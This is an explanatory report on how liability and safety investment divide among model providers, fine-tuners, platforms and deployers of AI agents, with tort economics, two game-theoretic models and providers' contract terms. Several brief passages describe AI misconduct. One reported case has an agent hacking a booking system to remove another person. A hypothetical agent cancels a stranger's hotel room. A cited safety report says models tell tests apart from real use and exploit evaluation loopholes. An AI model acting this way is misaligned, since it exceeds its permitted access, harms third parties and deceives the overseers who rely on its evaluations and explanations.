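# AI agents whose decider, risk controller and beneficiary are different parties

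## The parties behind an AI agent and their three roles

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a goal from a person, works out the steps towards it and carries them out on other computer systems. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system that also powers chatbots. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists three features that an agent adds to a language model. The user sets the goal, but the agent decides how to reach it and can change its approach as new information arrives. It can use software tools and recruit other AI systems to help. It also acts directly, making payments or concluding transactions that a chatbot could only recommend.

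An AI agent usually has several firms behind it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, mapped the market and found that companies selling agents largely take their models from separate model providers or derive them from open-source projects. So the business that chooses to use an agent may have had no part in training it, and the firm best able to make it safer may earn very little from any one use. If the agent causes a loss, courts and legislators can make any of several parties pay. Their choice affects how careful each party is and how much people use agents.

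### One booking agent and the firms behind it

A booking agent on a travel agency's website can involve five parties. A model provider trained the underlying language model and sells access to it. Another company, the fine-tuner, trained that model further on fare rules and old itineraries so that it would handle travel better. The platform, a software firm, turned the model into a product by connecting it to airline, hotel and payment systems and writing the interface. The travel agency is the deployer, the business that puts the agent to work. The end user is the traveller who asks for three nights in Lisbon. One firm can be several of these parties, and many agents have no fine-tuner.

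The names for these parties vary by author. The usual term for the model provider in American bills is "developer". Reed and colleagues call the firms in the middle that adapt a model "deployers" and the business at the end of the chain the "user". Each party has its own view of the agent and its own means of changing it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its training data, test results and known failure modes; little about any particular booking | Training, the safeguards inside the model, who gets access |
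| Fine-tuner | Its own travel data and tests; usually not the original training data | How the model behaves on travel tasks |
| Platform | Records of the agent's steps and of the tools it called | Tools, permissions, spending caps, whether a purchase waits for approval |
| Deployer (travel agency) | Its customers, their complaints, what a mistake costs them | Standing instructions, the settings the platform leaves open, staff review, whether to use the agent at all |
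| End user (traveller) | Their own plans and the confirmation screen | The request, and a yes or no to the purchase |

No party in the table has complete information. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* points out that a party can usually see and control only the components it manages. Reed and colleagues add that each party lacks different knowledge. Model providers know the limits of their models but not how customers will use them. The business at the end of the chain knows its own use best but may not know about flaws that a party earlier in the chain has already found. The firms in between adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the provider.

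Which party should act therefore depends on the risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of how the European Union's AI Act applies to agents, gives the example of an agent that reproduces sensitive training data. Changing the model addresses this more reliably than having every downstream firm add overlapping safeguards, and those firms depend on the provider's assurances about how the model behaves anyway. The platform or the agency should set a spending cap, however, because either can do so in a minute and the model provider doesn't know what a reasonable hotel bill is for this agency's customers.

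### Who decides, who controls the risk, who gains

The parties in this chain fill three roles. The decider chooses whether, where and how much to use the agent. In the example, this is mainly the travel agency, though each traveller also decides whether to book through the agent or telephone a human. A risk controller is any party that can lower the chance or size of harm, and every row of the table contains one. The beneficiary gains from the agent's use, in money or otherwise. The agency saves on wages, the provider and the platform collect fees, and the traveller saves an evening of comparing flights. There is also the party that bears the loss when something goes wrong, which may be the traveller or a third party who has no contract with anyone in the chain, such as another hotel guest.

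In older accident cases, one person often held all three roles. A self-employed courier decides how far to drive, maintains the brakes and keeps the earnings, so a court can influence every relevant decision by making the courier pay for a pedestrian's injuries. European liability proposals first combined the three roles for AI in the concept of an "operator", the party that decides on a system's use, controls its risk and benefits from it. No single party fits that description well in the case of the booking agent.

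Writers who divide responsibility along the chain tend to emphasize one role. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers and would hold whoever controls a layer liable for its failures, regardless of who owns the finished system on paper. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more weight to the decision to use the agent. It describes an agent as a wrapper around a language model and a set of independent tools, and makes the wrapper responsible for shielding the end user and dealing with the aftermath of harm to third parties. But it leaves the end user with the final responsibility for having used the chain. The economics of accident law helps explain why both control and the decision to use an agent matter, and why a rule aimed at only one of them can go wrong.

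### The cheapest cost avoider

Two liability rules recur in this subject. Negligence makes a party pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Economists often express the negligence standard with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose cost (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) times the loss (L).

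On grounds of efficiency, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi held that accident law should minimize the sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) derives a sequence of principles from this aim. When it is unclear whether an activity is worth its costs, those costs should fall on the party best placed to compare them with the activity's benefits. For accidents, this suggests the party that can avoid them at the lowest cost, now generally known as the cheapest cost avoider. If nobody can tell who that is, the costs should fall on whoever can most easily induce the right party to act.

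Under the Hand formula, a judge or jury compares the cost of the precaution with the cost of the accident. *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a Yale Law Journal article by Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), proposes that the court instead identify the party in the best position to make that comparison and act on it. The court then holds that party liable and leaves the comparison to it. This is easy when a single party controls the risk, as in an Italian case that Pardolesi and Tassone describe in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*. A pupil fell against the glass wall of a school gym, and in 2003 the Tribunal of Venice held the education authorities liable. One of its reasons was that the cost should fall on the party best able to control the risk, since the girl could have done nothing except perhaps skip the class.

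The cheapest avoider is harder to identify in an agent's supply chain because the party best placed to judge a risk is not always the party best placed to act on it. Calabresi and Hirschoff noted this problem in a footnote, and the court must then weigh one advantage against the other. Gabison and Xian observe that users may be unable to tell whether an agent has a defect, and that even those who can tell may be unable to change how it works, which points to the AI provider as the cheapest avoider. But they also observe that providers cannot anticipate what users will do with the agent, so providers face a risk they cannot measure.

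The case for the provider is stronger because many customers rely on the same model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, identifies dependence on a small number of underlying models as a structural pattern in the market. A repair to one of those models can reach many products, while a travel agency's repair protects only its own customers. This argument concerns the cost of a fix, however, and applies only to harm that a change in the model can prevent.

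### Care and activity level

A party that takes every sensible precaution will still cause some accidents, and the more it does, the more it will cause. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, built a model around the distinction between care, which is how carefully someone does something, and activity level, which is how much of it they do. In the standard example of driving, slowing down near a school is care and the number of miles driven is activity level. *Sharing Residual Liability*, a later treatment of the same theory, notes that someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is roughly ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000.

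In Shavell's model, a negligence rule leads drivers to take proper care but also to drive too much, because it doesn't control their activity level. A driver who meets the standard of care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the driver considers only the pleasure of driving when deciding whether to take another trip. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident, and so drives carefully and skips trips that are worth less than the expected harm to pedestrians.

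This result assumes that only the injurer's behaviour matters. Shavell proves that when victims can also reduce accidents, by crossing streets carefully and walking less, no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can get everyone's behaviour right. Each side would choose the right amount of activity only if it bore the whole loss, and a payment from one to the other cannot leave the whole loss with both.

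The booking agent's provider determines much of the care taken, through training and safeguards, while the agency chooses how many bookings to hand over. If liability followed control of a layer, as in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the provider would have a reason to train a safer model. But the agency would have no direct reason to consider whether the agent should handle a particular kind of booking at all, unless the provider passed on the cost of liability.

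### The judgment-proof problem

All of this assumes that the liable party can pay. A party is judgment-proof if it is too poor, or too hard to find, to pay for the harm it causes. In an example from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), an injurer with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability.

In the model, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L is the loss. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. An injurer who is indifferent to risk, faces strict liability and has assets y smaller than L will minimise x + p(x)y instead. Each unit of care therefore saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer takes too little care. Below some level of assets, the injurer's best choice is to take no care at all. The injurer also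 engages in too much risky activity, because a venture looks more profitable when the owner will never bear part of its cost.

Negligence is somewhat better than strict liability at getting injurers to take care. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care is not liable at all, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. Even injurers who could not cover the full loss may therefore find it worthwhile to meet the standard, though very poor ones still do not.

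Such parties are also reluctant to buy insurance. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. Shavell finds that if they do buy it, they are less inclined to take on too many risky activities, because the premium makes them pay for the expected loss. Whether they become more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can check that a platform has installed a spending cap. It would have more trouble checking how attentively a travel agency's staff review the AI agent's bookings, and in that case the cover could make them less attentive.

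### Customers and strangers

Suppose the agent books the wrong dates and the traveller loses the price of the room. The traveller and the agency can deal with this risk through their contract. The agency can charge for a refund guarantee, or sell the booking more cheaply without one. Shavell uses the example of food poisoning in restaurants to show that if customers know how risky each seller is, the market produces the right level of care even when sellers are not liable. Diners add the expected cost of illness to the menu price and avoid cheap but dirty kitchens.

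The condition is demanding, because if diners know only how risky restaurants are on average, a kitchen that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals and has no reason to spend more. Travellers are probably in this position with AI booking agents, since they can hardly tell which travel agency uses the safer one. Strict liability solves the problem, at least where money can make up for the loss, because customers who expect compensation no longer need to judge the risk.

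People who buy nothing from an AI agent's makers can still be harmed by it, but they have no price to refuse. In August 2026 Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* described an incident in Australia in which a man asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else, who had bought nothing from its makers. In principle, people can bargain over any risk. Calabresi and Melamed accept that without transaction costs the parties would reach an efficient result wherever the law first placed the right, but they stress that this broad assumption includes perfect knowledge and free negotiation. To bargain this way, a hotel guest would have to find every agency whose agent might one day cancel the guest's room, and pay each of them to be careful.

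The price therefore doesn't include the cost of harm to strangers unless the law adds it. In Shavell's taxi example, if careful drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, fares cover only the cost of running the taxi, so passengers take too many rides and more pedestrians get hurt.

Contracts between the firms in the chain remain useful. Gabison and Xian argue that providers and users can divide liability between themselves once legislators and courts have decided who initially bears it. The law has to assign liability first because a firm that isn't liable to third parties has no liability to pass on and no reason to pay anyone else to reduce the risk.

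### A worked example

In this example, the booking agent causes strangers expected harm of 10,000 a year, in any currency. The model provider can halve that harm for 1,000. The travel agency can also halve it by having staff check every booking, but that costs 8,000. The agency gains 7,000 a year from the agent after paying its ordinary subscription.

If nobody is liable, the agency uses the agent and neither firm pays for a fix. The agency gains 7,000 and strangers lose 10,000, so society is 3,000 worse off.

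Now suppose that only the agency is liable, and that its liability is strict. Using the agent as it stands would cost the agency 10,000 for a gain of 7,000. Checking every booking would cost even more, with 8,000 for the checks and 5,000 for the remaining harm. The agency therefore gives up the agent unless it can pay the provider for the cheaper fix. With that fix, the remaining harm costs 5,000, which leaves 2,000 of the gain, so the agency would pay up to 2,000 for work that costs 1,000. The deal would leave society 1,000 better off, but a useful service disappears if the two cannot agree, perhaps because the provider sells on standard terms and does not negotiate with small travel agencies.

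If only the provider is liable, no such deal is necessary. The provider makes the fix because it costs 1,000 and reduces the harm from 10,000 to 5,000. Society then gains 1,000 from the agency's use. Suppose a smaller agency with the same risks gains only 2,000 from the agent. Its use costs 6,000 even after the fix, so it should not use the agent. It won't if the provider adds the 6,000 to the agency's price. But if the provider charges every customer the same rate because it cannot see who uses the agent in risky ways, the smaller agency keeps using it and society loses 4,000.

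A negligence rule gives the same result. A court applying the Hand formula would find the provider negligent for skipping a precaution that costs 1,000 and saves 5,000, so the provider takes it and then owes nothing. The agency is not negligent for skipping checks that cost 8,000 and save at most 5,000. Strangers bear the remaining harm, and the small agency has no reason to stop. Negligence may be the more realistic case in the United States. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

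Making the agency liable may not work if the agency has too few assets to pay for the harm. Suppose the expected harm of 10,000 is a one-in-a-hundred chance of a loss of 1,000,000, and the agency owns 100,000. Its expected payment is only 1,000, so it would willingly use the agent. It would offer the provider at most 500 for a fix that halves the chance of an accident, and the fix costs more than that. The yearly results for society with each of the two agencies are as follows.

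| Who pays for harm to strangers | Agency gaining 7,000 | Agency gaining 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −3,000 | −8,000 |
| Agency, which cannot buy the provider's fix | 0 (no use) | 0 (no use) |
| Agency, which can buy the fix | +1,000 | 0 (no use) |
| Provider, with a price that reflects the risk | +1,000 | 0 (no use) |
| Provider, with the same price for everyone | +1,000 | −4,000 |
| Provider, only if negligent | +1,000 | −4,000 |
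| Agency, with assets of only 100,000 | −3,000 | −8,000 |

Two of the arrangements reach the best result for both agencies, and each depends on something besides the liability rule. One needs a working bargain between the firms and an agency that can pay. The other needs a provider that knows enough about its customers to charge them for their risk.

### Tracing a loss to one of several firms

The example also assumes that everyone knows what caused the harm and what would have prevented it. Suppose the hotel is full and the booking agent cancels another guest's reservation to free a room. The provider's training may have left the model too ready to exploit a weakness in a website. The fine-tuner may have rewarded only completed bookings. The platform gave the agent access that allowed cancellations, and the agency told it to get a room no matter what. Any one of these firms might have been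 able to prevent the harm, and each can blame the others.

Reed and colleagues explain why evidence about such cases is hard to gather. Firms keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A firm may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks first appear in use because they arise only when components from different firms interact. The agent's own account cannot settle the matter either, because a language model asked to explain its reasoning will give a plausible answer that may not be true.

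If a model passed its pre-release tests and then failed at the travel agency, the model provider could still be responsible, because the test results do not show that someone downstream introduced the fault. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. They also note that firms frequently adapt general-purpose systems to particular fields.

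Victims may not need to reconstruct every step. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances without access to the underlying data. The guest with the cancelled room could make a similar argument, since a properly working booking system does not give away an occupied room. That would help to establish that something in the chain was at fault, but the court would still have to decide which of the four firms should pay.

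## Two economic models of a provider and the firms that build on it

A rule that makes one firm in the chain responsible for safety also changes what the other firms do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's work to warn that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that the rule does not hold responsible will tend to invest too little in reducing it. Two recent papers analyze what happens when a model provider moves first and other firms build on its model. Their conclusions differ on a modest safety standard that applies only to the downstream firm, which adapts the model and sells the result.

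### A provider and one downstream firm

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider, G, and a "domain specialist", D, which could be a fine-tuner, a platform or a deployer that customises the model. A regulator first announces safety floors, or minimum safety levels, for the provider's model, the finished product or both. The two firms then bargain over δ, the provider's share of the revenue. The provider brings the model to a safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Finally, the firms divide the revenue from the product. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

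In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms invest in, and their payoffs are:

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of producing it. Cost rises with the square of the safety added, so each further unit costs more than the last. The downstream firm pays only for what it adds to the provider's work. The equations don't include accidents or lawsuits. The firms invest in safety because customers pay more for a safer product.

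Economists solve such a game from the last move backwards. Another unit of safety brings the downstream firm (1 − δ)r and costs it 2c₁(β₁ − β₀), so it stops when the two are equal:

β₁ = β₀ + (1 − δ)r / 2c₁

It therefore adds the same amount of safety whatever the provider has done. The provider can foresee this, and knows that each unit it contributes will raise final safety by a full unit. That unit brings the provider δr and costs it 2c₀β₀, so it chooses:

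β₀ = δr / 2c₀

### How a weak floor can lower safety

Suppose the regulator now requires the finished product to meet a minimum safety level slightly below the one it would have reached anyway. Without this rule, any cut in the provider's safety work would make the final product less safe by the same amount. The rule forces the downstream firm to make up the difference, at least up to the minimum, or leave the market. The provider can therefore stop investing in safety, lose a little revenue and save its whole safety budget.

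Laufer draws a comparison with food safety in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If the law required restaurants to inspect every ingredient but placed no duties on large suppliers, the suppliers could relax their own quality controls and leave the checking to the restaurants.

The numbers in this example are not from the paper, and the revenue share is fixed, whereas the paper lets the firms bargain over it. Let r = 2, δ = 1/2 and c₀ = c₁ = 1/2. The provider's payoff is then β₁ − β₀²/2, and the downstream firm's is β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²/2.

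Without regulation, the provider invests 1 and the downstream firm adds 1, so final safety is 2. Each firm receives 2 in revenue, spends 0.5 and keeps 1.5.

With a downstream floor of 1.8, the provider does better by investing nothing. The downstream firm would like to stop at 1 but has to reach 1.8, which costs it 1.62 and leaves it 0.18, still better than leaving the market. The provider now earns 1.8 instead of 1.5. It has cut its contribution by 1 while the downstream firm has increased its own by only 0.8, so final safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

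With a downstream floor of 2.5, the downstream firm would leave the market if the provider invested nothing, because it would have to spend 3.125 to earn 2.5. The provider must therefore invest just enough to keep it in the market. This minimum is θ − √((1 − δ)rθ/c₁), where θ is the downstream floor, or about 0.26 here. Final safety rises to 2.5, but the provider takes all the profit.

| Safety floors | Provider's investment | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
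|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Downstream 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Downstream 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 2.47 | 0 |
| Upstream 1, downstream 1.8 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Upstream 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| Upstream 2, downstream 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In this example, any downstream floor between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety. With a floor below 1.5, the provider would lose more revenue than it saved. A floor above 2 forces safety higher than the market would have, though at a high cost. A downstream floor of 2.5 and an upstream floor of 1.5 produce equally safe products, but the two firms together spend about 2.53 on safety under the downstream floor and 1.63 under the upstream one. Sharing the work is cheaper because costs rise steeply for a firm that does nearly all of it.

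Laufer and colleagues prove that this result is general. In every game of this form where both firms get some of the revenue, some floor below the unregulated level will reduce safety. This is because, with a floor just below that level, the provider can save a substantial amount by cutting its investment and lose almost no revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the provider gets a larger share of the revenue.

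Bargaining over that share affects who does the safety work more than it affects final safety. In the paper's example, with r = c₀ = c₁ = 1, unregulated safety is 0.5 and the regulator sets a downstream floor of 0.49. If the firms choose the split that maximises their combined payoff, the provider's share rises from a half to about 88 per cent. The provider then does half the safety work, which it would not do with an equal split, but final safety still falls to 0.49. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares and found harmful floors under each of the three bargaining rules they tried.

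In the later version, firms invest in performance as well as safety. Weak floors can still reduce safety if the firms would have invested in both without regulation and if working on one does not make the other too expensive. A floor cannot reduce safety where the market would have produced none.

### Floors for both firms

Adding an upstream floor of 1 to the downstream floor of 1.8 brings safety back to 2, because the provider can no longer withdraw. But the provider prefers its original investment only if the upstream floor is above about 0.77. With an upstream floor of 0.5, for example, it would invest 0.5, keep about 1.68 and leave the downstream firm to bring the product up to 1.8. Laufer and colleagues find that weak floors can backfire even when they apply to both firms, but not when they apply to the provider alone.

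Higher floors can make the product safer and both firms richer. With an upstream floor of 2 and a downstream floor of 4, safety doubles and each firm earns 2 instead of 1.5. Without a regulator, an agreement between the firms to meet these levels would not hold. Once the provider had delivered a model with a safety level of 2, the downstream firm could add 1 instead of the promised 2 and earn 2.5. The provider would then earn only 1. Expecting this, it would not invest 2.

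The floors make the promise believable. In the paper's terms, regulation acts as a commitment device, which might explain why some AI companies ask for it. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which they have a different motive, because common rules relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals by sacrificing safety.

A contract could do the same job if it specified each firm's safety work and a court could check that work. Laufer and colleagues leave such contracts to future research and let the firms agree only on how to divide revenue. Their result therefore supports regulation more strongly where safety work is hard to describe in a contract, although a regulator would also have trouble measuring that work.

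### Competing firms and a negotiated fee

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also models a single provider but adds several downstream firms that compete with one another. In one of its examples, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money but might give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation.

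The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each agency then negotiates its access fee with the provider and chooses how much safety training to add. Finally, the agencies compete as in the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to sell and the market price adjusts until customers buy everything on offer.

An agency's cost per unit of sales, including the expected cost of accidents, is:

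c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^z

The provider's safety data is n and the agency's own is k. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because data that the provider collects for general use is less effective for a particular business. More data reduces the accident cost b, at a rate set by z (β in the paper). The term a includes the accident costs that training cannot remove. In the main version of the model, the agencies bear all the accident costs and the provider bears none directly.

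An agency keeps collecting data until another data point would cost more than it saves. This sets a target for the provider's data and its own combined, and the agency collects only enough to reach it. If the target is 100 and the provider's data is worth 40, the agency adds 60. If the provider's data is worth more than 100, the agency adds nothing.

The provider earns a return on safety only through its fees. A safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay more for access, but the provider can negotiate only part of that saving for itself. Suppose additional training would save each agency 100 and cost the provider 60 per agency. A provider that captures half the saving would recover only 50 per agency, so it would decline to do the training. The agencies would have been willing to cover the full cost, but they negotiate separately, and only after the provider has made its decision.

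The provider can collect far less data than the amount that would maximise the industry's profits. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription and still do some safety training of their own. If the provider captures half the gains and ρ is also 1/2, it collects only about a quarter of that amount.

### What competition does to safety

Tsoy finds that competing downstream firms, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. They do so because an agency that reduces its accident costs can win customers from its rivals, and it counts this as a gain even though it is mostly a transfer within the industry.

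The size of the effect depends on the number of firms, m, and on how similar their products are. Tsoy measures similarity by γ, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. A cut in one firm's costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to that firm as to the industry. With five agencies and γ = 1/2, the ratio is 7/3. If z is 1, each agency's target for safety data is about 53 per cent above the level that maximises industry profits, but slightly below the best level when customers' gains from lower prices are included.

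In Tsoy's model, however, total safety investment can fall as the first few agencies enter a market and rise once there are many. Each additional agency takes sales from the others, which then have less to gain from preventing accidents. The provider's incentive grows, because one improvement to its model can earn higher fees from every customer. With enough customers, the provider may invest so much in safety that the agencies add nothing.

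This competition is among the provider's customers, whereas the University of Chicago study concerns competition between AI developers, where speed matters and safety can suffer. Tsoy also briefly considers a market with several providers, and argues that they would charge lower fees but invest the same amount in safety. That argument assumes that customers find it costly to switch providers, and it doesn't account for any race to release a model first.

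### When the provider passes liability on

An appendix to Tsoy's paper models a provider that is liable for accidents at its customers' businesses. It assumes that customers pay by the token (the unit of text providers usually use to measure usage), and that each negotiation now covers the agency's safety training as well as its fee. The provider has a reason to insist on some training because it will pay for part of the harm.

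If the law simply moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees by enough to offset its new liability, and every firm's profit and safety investment stay the same. An agency that used to pay 10 in expected accident costs might instead pay 6, plus 4 more in fees.

If the provider's liability is instead added to what the agencies already bear, the fee still rises, but the firms together pay more for accidents. This encourages investment in training that can prevent accidents. But it also makes the product less profitable, so the firms sell less of it and have less reason to make it safer.

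The new liability makes the firms invest more in safety if it raises the product (1 − a − a_p − w)(b + b_p), and less if it lowers it, where w is the cost of running the model. The liability adds b_p for accidents that more training would prevent and a_p for those it would not. Suppose that 1 − a − w is 0.8 and b is 0.02, so the product is 0.016 before the change. If a_p is 0.04 and b_p is 0.01, the product rises to about 0.023 and the firms invest more. If a_p is 0.1 and b_p is only 0.001, it falls to about 0.015 and they invest less.

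The finding that it doesn't matter which firm is liable holds only if the firms know the risks, can pay for the harm and can negotiate a separate price for each customer, which the provider in the booking-agent example could not always do.

### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a floor on either the provider or the downstream agencies never lowers total safety investment. A downstream floor below the agencies' own target has no effect, and a higher one makes them collect more data without causing the provider to collect less. A very strict floor can still make the provider's AI model unprofitable, in which case agencies may stop using it or the provider may leave the market.

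Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and to the absence of a direct model of downstream competition and bargaining. The costs determine how a downstream firm responds when the provider does less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firm adds a fixed amount of safety, so without a floor the provider's cuts reduce final safety. In Tsoy's model, the agencies aim for a fixed total and make up for such cuts without being required to, so a weak floor gives the provider no additional protection.

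When the firms agree on payment matters at least as much. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they settle the revenue share before the provider invests, and the downstream firm then pays the full cost of filling any gap. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates after investing, with customers who will pay less for an AI model that needs more work.

Changing only the payment in the earlier numerical example removes the backfiring. Suppose the downstream firm keeps the revenue and pays a lump-sum fee, which the two firms negotiate after the provider has invested. The fee splits equally what remains after the downstream firm's safety costs. Without regulation, the provider invests 1 and final safety is 3. With a downstream floor of 2.8, a provider that invested nothing would earn 0.84, compared with 1.5 if it invested 1, because the downstream firm would have to spend 3.92 on safety and would pay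 a lower fee. The provider therefore still invests 1, and safety stays at 3. Costs are still quadratic and there is still only one downstream firm, so competition does not explain the change.

The danger of a weak downstream rule thus depends largely on whether the provider shares the cost of the work it leaves to others. A large customer that can negotiate its price, or threaten to stop using the model, is closer to Tsoy's agencies. A small travel agency that pays a published rate is probably worse off, since its bill won't fall when it has to spend more on checks. But the agency doesn't share its revenue with the provider either, so neither model fits it exactly.

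### Penalties, disasters and strangers

Both papers assume that regulators can measure safety and that firms obey the safety floors. Under the downstream floor of 1.8 in the table, the downstream firm earns 0.18 if it complies. It would earn 0.5 if it stopped at a safety level of 1, so an expected penalty of less than 0.32 would not deter it from violating the floor. If the provider had invested nothing because it expected its customer to comply, final safety would be 1, half the unregulated level. A provider that foresaw the violation would go back to investing 1.

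Neither model includes judgment-proof firms, which may ignore even a large penalty because they could not pay it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a firm that would lose money leaves the market before any harm occurs, and in Tsoy's model, firms always pay their accident costs. Firms are least likely to be able to cover very large losses, but Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and models smaller errors that become steadily rarer as training data grows. Laufer and colleagues represent every kind of safety by a single number and do not treat rare disasters separately.

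People outside the market have no influence on the firms in either model. In Laufer and colleagues' model, firms care about safety only as far as it brings in revenue. Customers may pay for very little protection against harm to strangers, and then a weak safety floor can't reduce that protection much. The danger of backfiring is greater for the kinds of safety that customers already value, such as accurate bookings.

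The firms in Tsoy's model respond to accidents that cost them money through penalties or lost reputation. Another appendix adds the harm to consumers that penalties do not cover, but only to the calculation of social welfare, so it doesn't change what the firms do. Counting this harm can even lower the best level of safety investment, because safer models are cheaper to use, which leads firms to sell more and increases the number of accidents that training cannot prevent.

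If the booking agent cancels a guest's hotel room, the guest therefore gains nothing when the provider and the travel agency divide the same liability differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that such a contract allocates losses between the two firms and leaves out the person harmed.

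## What providers' contracts leave to their customers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish the standard contracts under which businesses buy access to their models. The firms in the two economic models bargain over money, but a small business usually accepts the provider's terms with a click. All three providers make the customer largely responsible for an agent's mistakes. They promise to pay mainly for claims that a model or its output infringed copyright or other intellectual property.

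### Customers supervise the agent and answer for it

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a section on the company's agents, which it calls "dots". Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and are responsible for what it does on their behalf. They must set appropriate limits, review the agent's actions and watch their accounts for mistaken purchases. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the user must raise the problem with the bank or payment company. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these duties to 30 September.

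Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* (2025), which Google has since replaced, covered a product that could include AI agents working on a customer's behalf. The terms made customers "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising the agents, for authorising their access to data and systems, and "for all actions they perform".

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have a similar effect without a clause on agents. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must judge whether outputs suit its purpose, including where a human should review them before use. A draft email is easy to review first, but an agent's output may be a command that another computer carries out at once. Reviewing such outputs before use means approving individual actions, which removes much of the reason for having an agent.

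The same pattern can repeat between a provider's customer and that customer's own users. OpenAI lets customers build and share their own versions of ChatGPT. Between OpenAI and the builder, the builder alone is responsible for the instructions and connections it adds and for output based on them. OpenAI tells users to choose only versions they know and trust. A traveller using a travel agency's agent would have to judge the agency's settings without being able to see them.

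| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Commercial and service-specific terms, undated | Services Agreement, May 2025 (replaced January 2026); Service terms, November 2026 | Gemini Business terms, November 2025 (since replaced); Google Cloud terms, 2026 |
| Who supervises | Customer decides where human review is appropriate | User sets instructions and limits and reviews actions | Gemini Business customer configures and supervises |
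| Who answers for actions | Customer, for all activity under its account | User, including for purchases | Gemini Business customer, for all actions |
| Warranties and disclaimers | "As is", with no promise of accuracy | Service will broadly match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | Cloud: no liability for customers' own models or separately licensed products |
| Liability cap | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Cloud: a limit on the amount |
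| Provider indemnifies | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Cloud: claims involving listed AI services |
| Customer indemnifies or answers for | Claims about its inputs or data, or use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Claims about its applications or content, or use that breaks the agreement | Gemini Business: the administrator answers for everyone on its team |
| Monitoring | May keep and review data from designated models | May use customer content to prevent abuse | Cloud: may log prompts if its tools detect possible abuse |
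| Suspension and changes | May suspend for security, suspected breach, law or cost; may change terms on 30 days' notice | May suspend for breach, law or a security emergency; may update the service | Cloud: a separate suspension clause for AI safety and abuse |

### How a cap tied to fees works

Suppose a business paid a provider 50,000 over the past year to run an agent, and the agent then causes the business a loss of 2 million. Even if the provider was at fault, a cap of twelve months' fees limits its payment to 50,000, or 2.5 per cent of the loss, and the business bears the other 1.95 million.

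The business may recover less than that. Anthropic excludes liability for lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data before the cap applies. If 1.97 million of the loss is missed sales and 30,000 is the cost of repairing the system, the business can claim at most the 30,000. These limits apply to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, as far as the law allows.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also excluded indirect losses such as lost profits, but neither that exclusion nor the cap applied to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In a case of ordinary carelessness, a customer with the same fees and loss would have been in much the same position.

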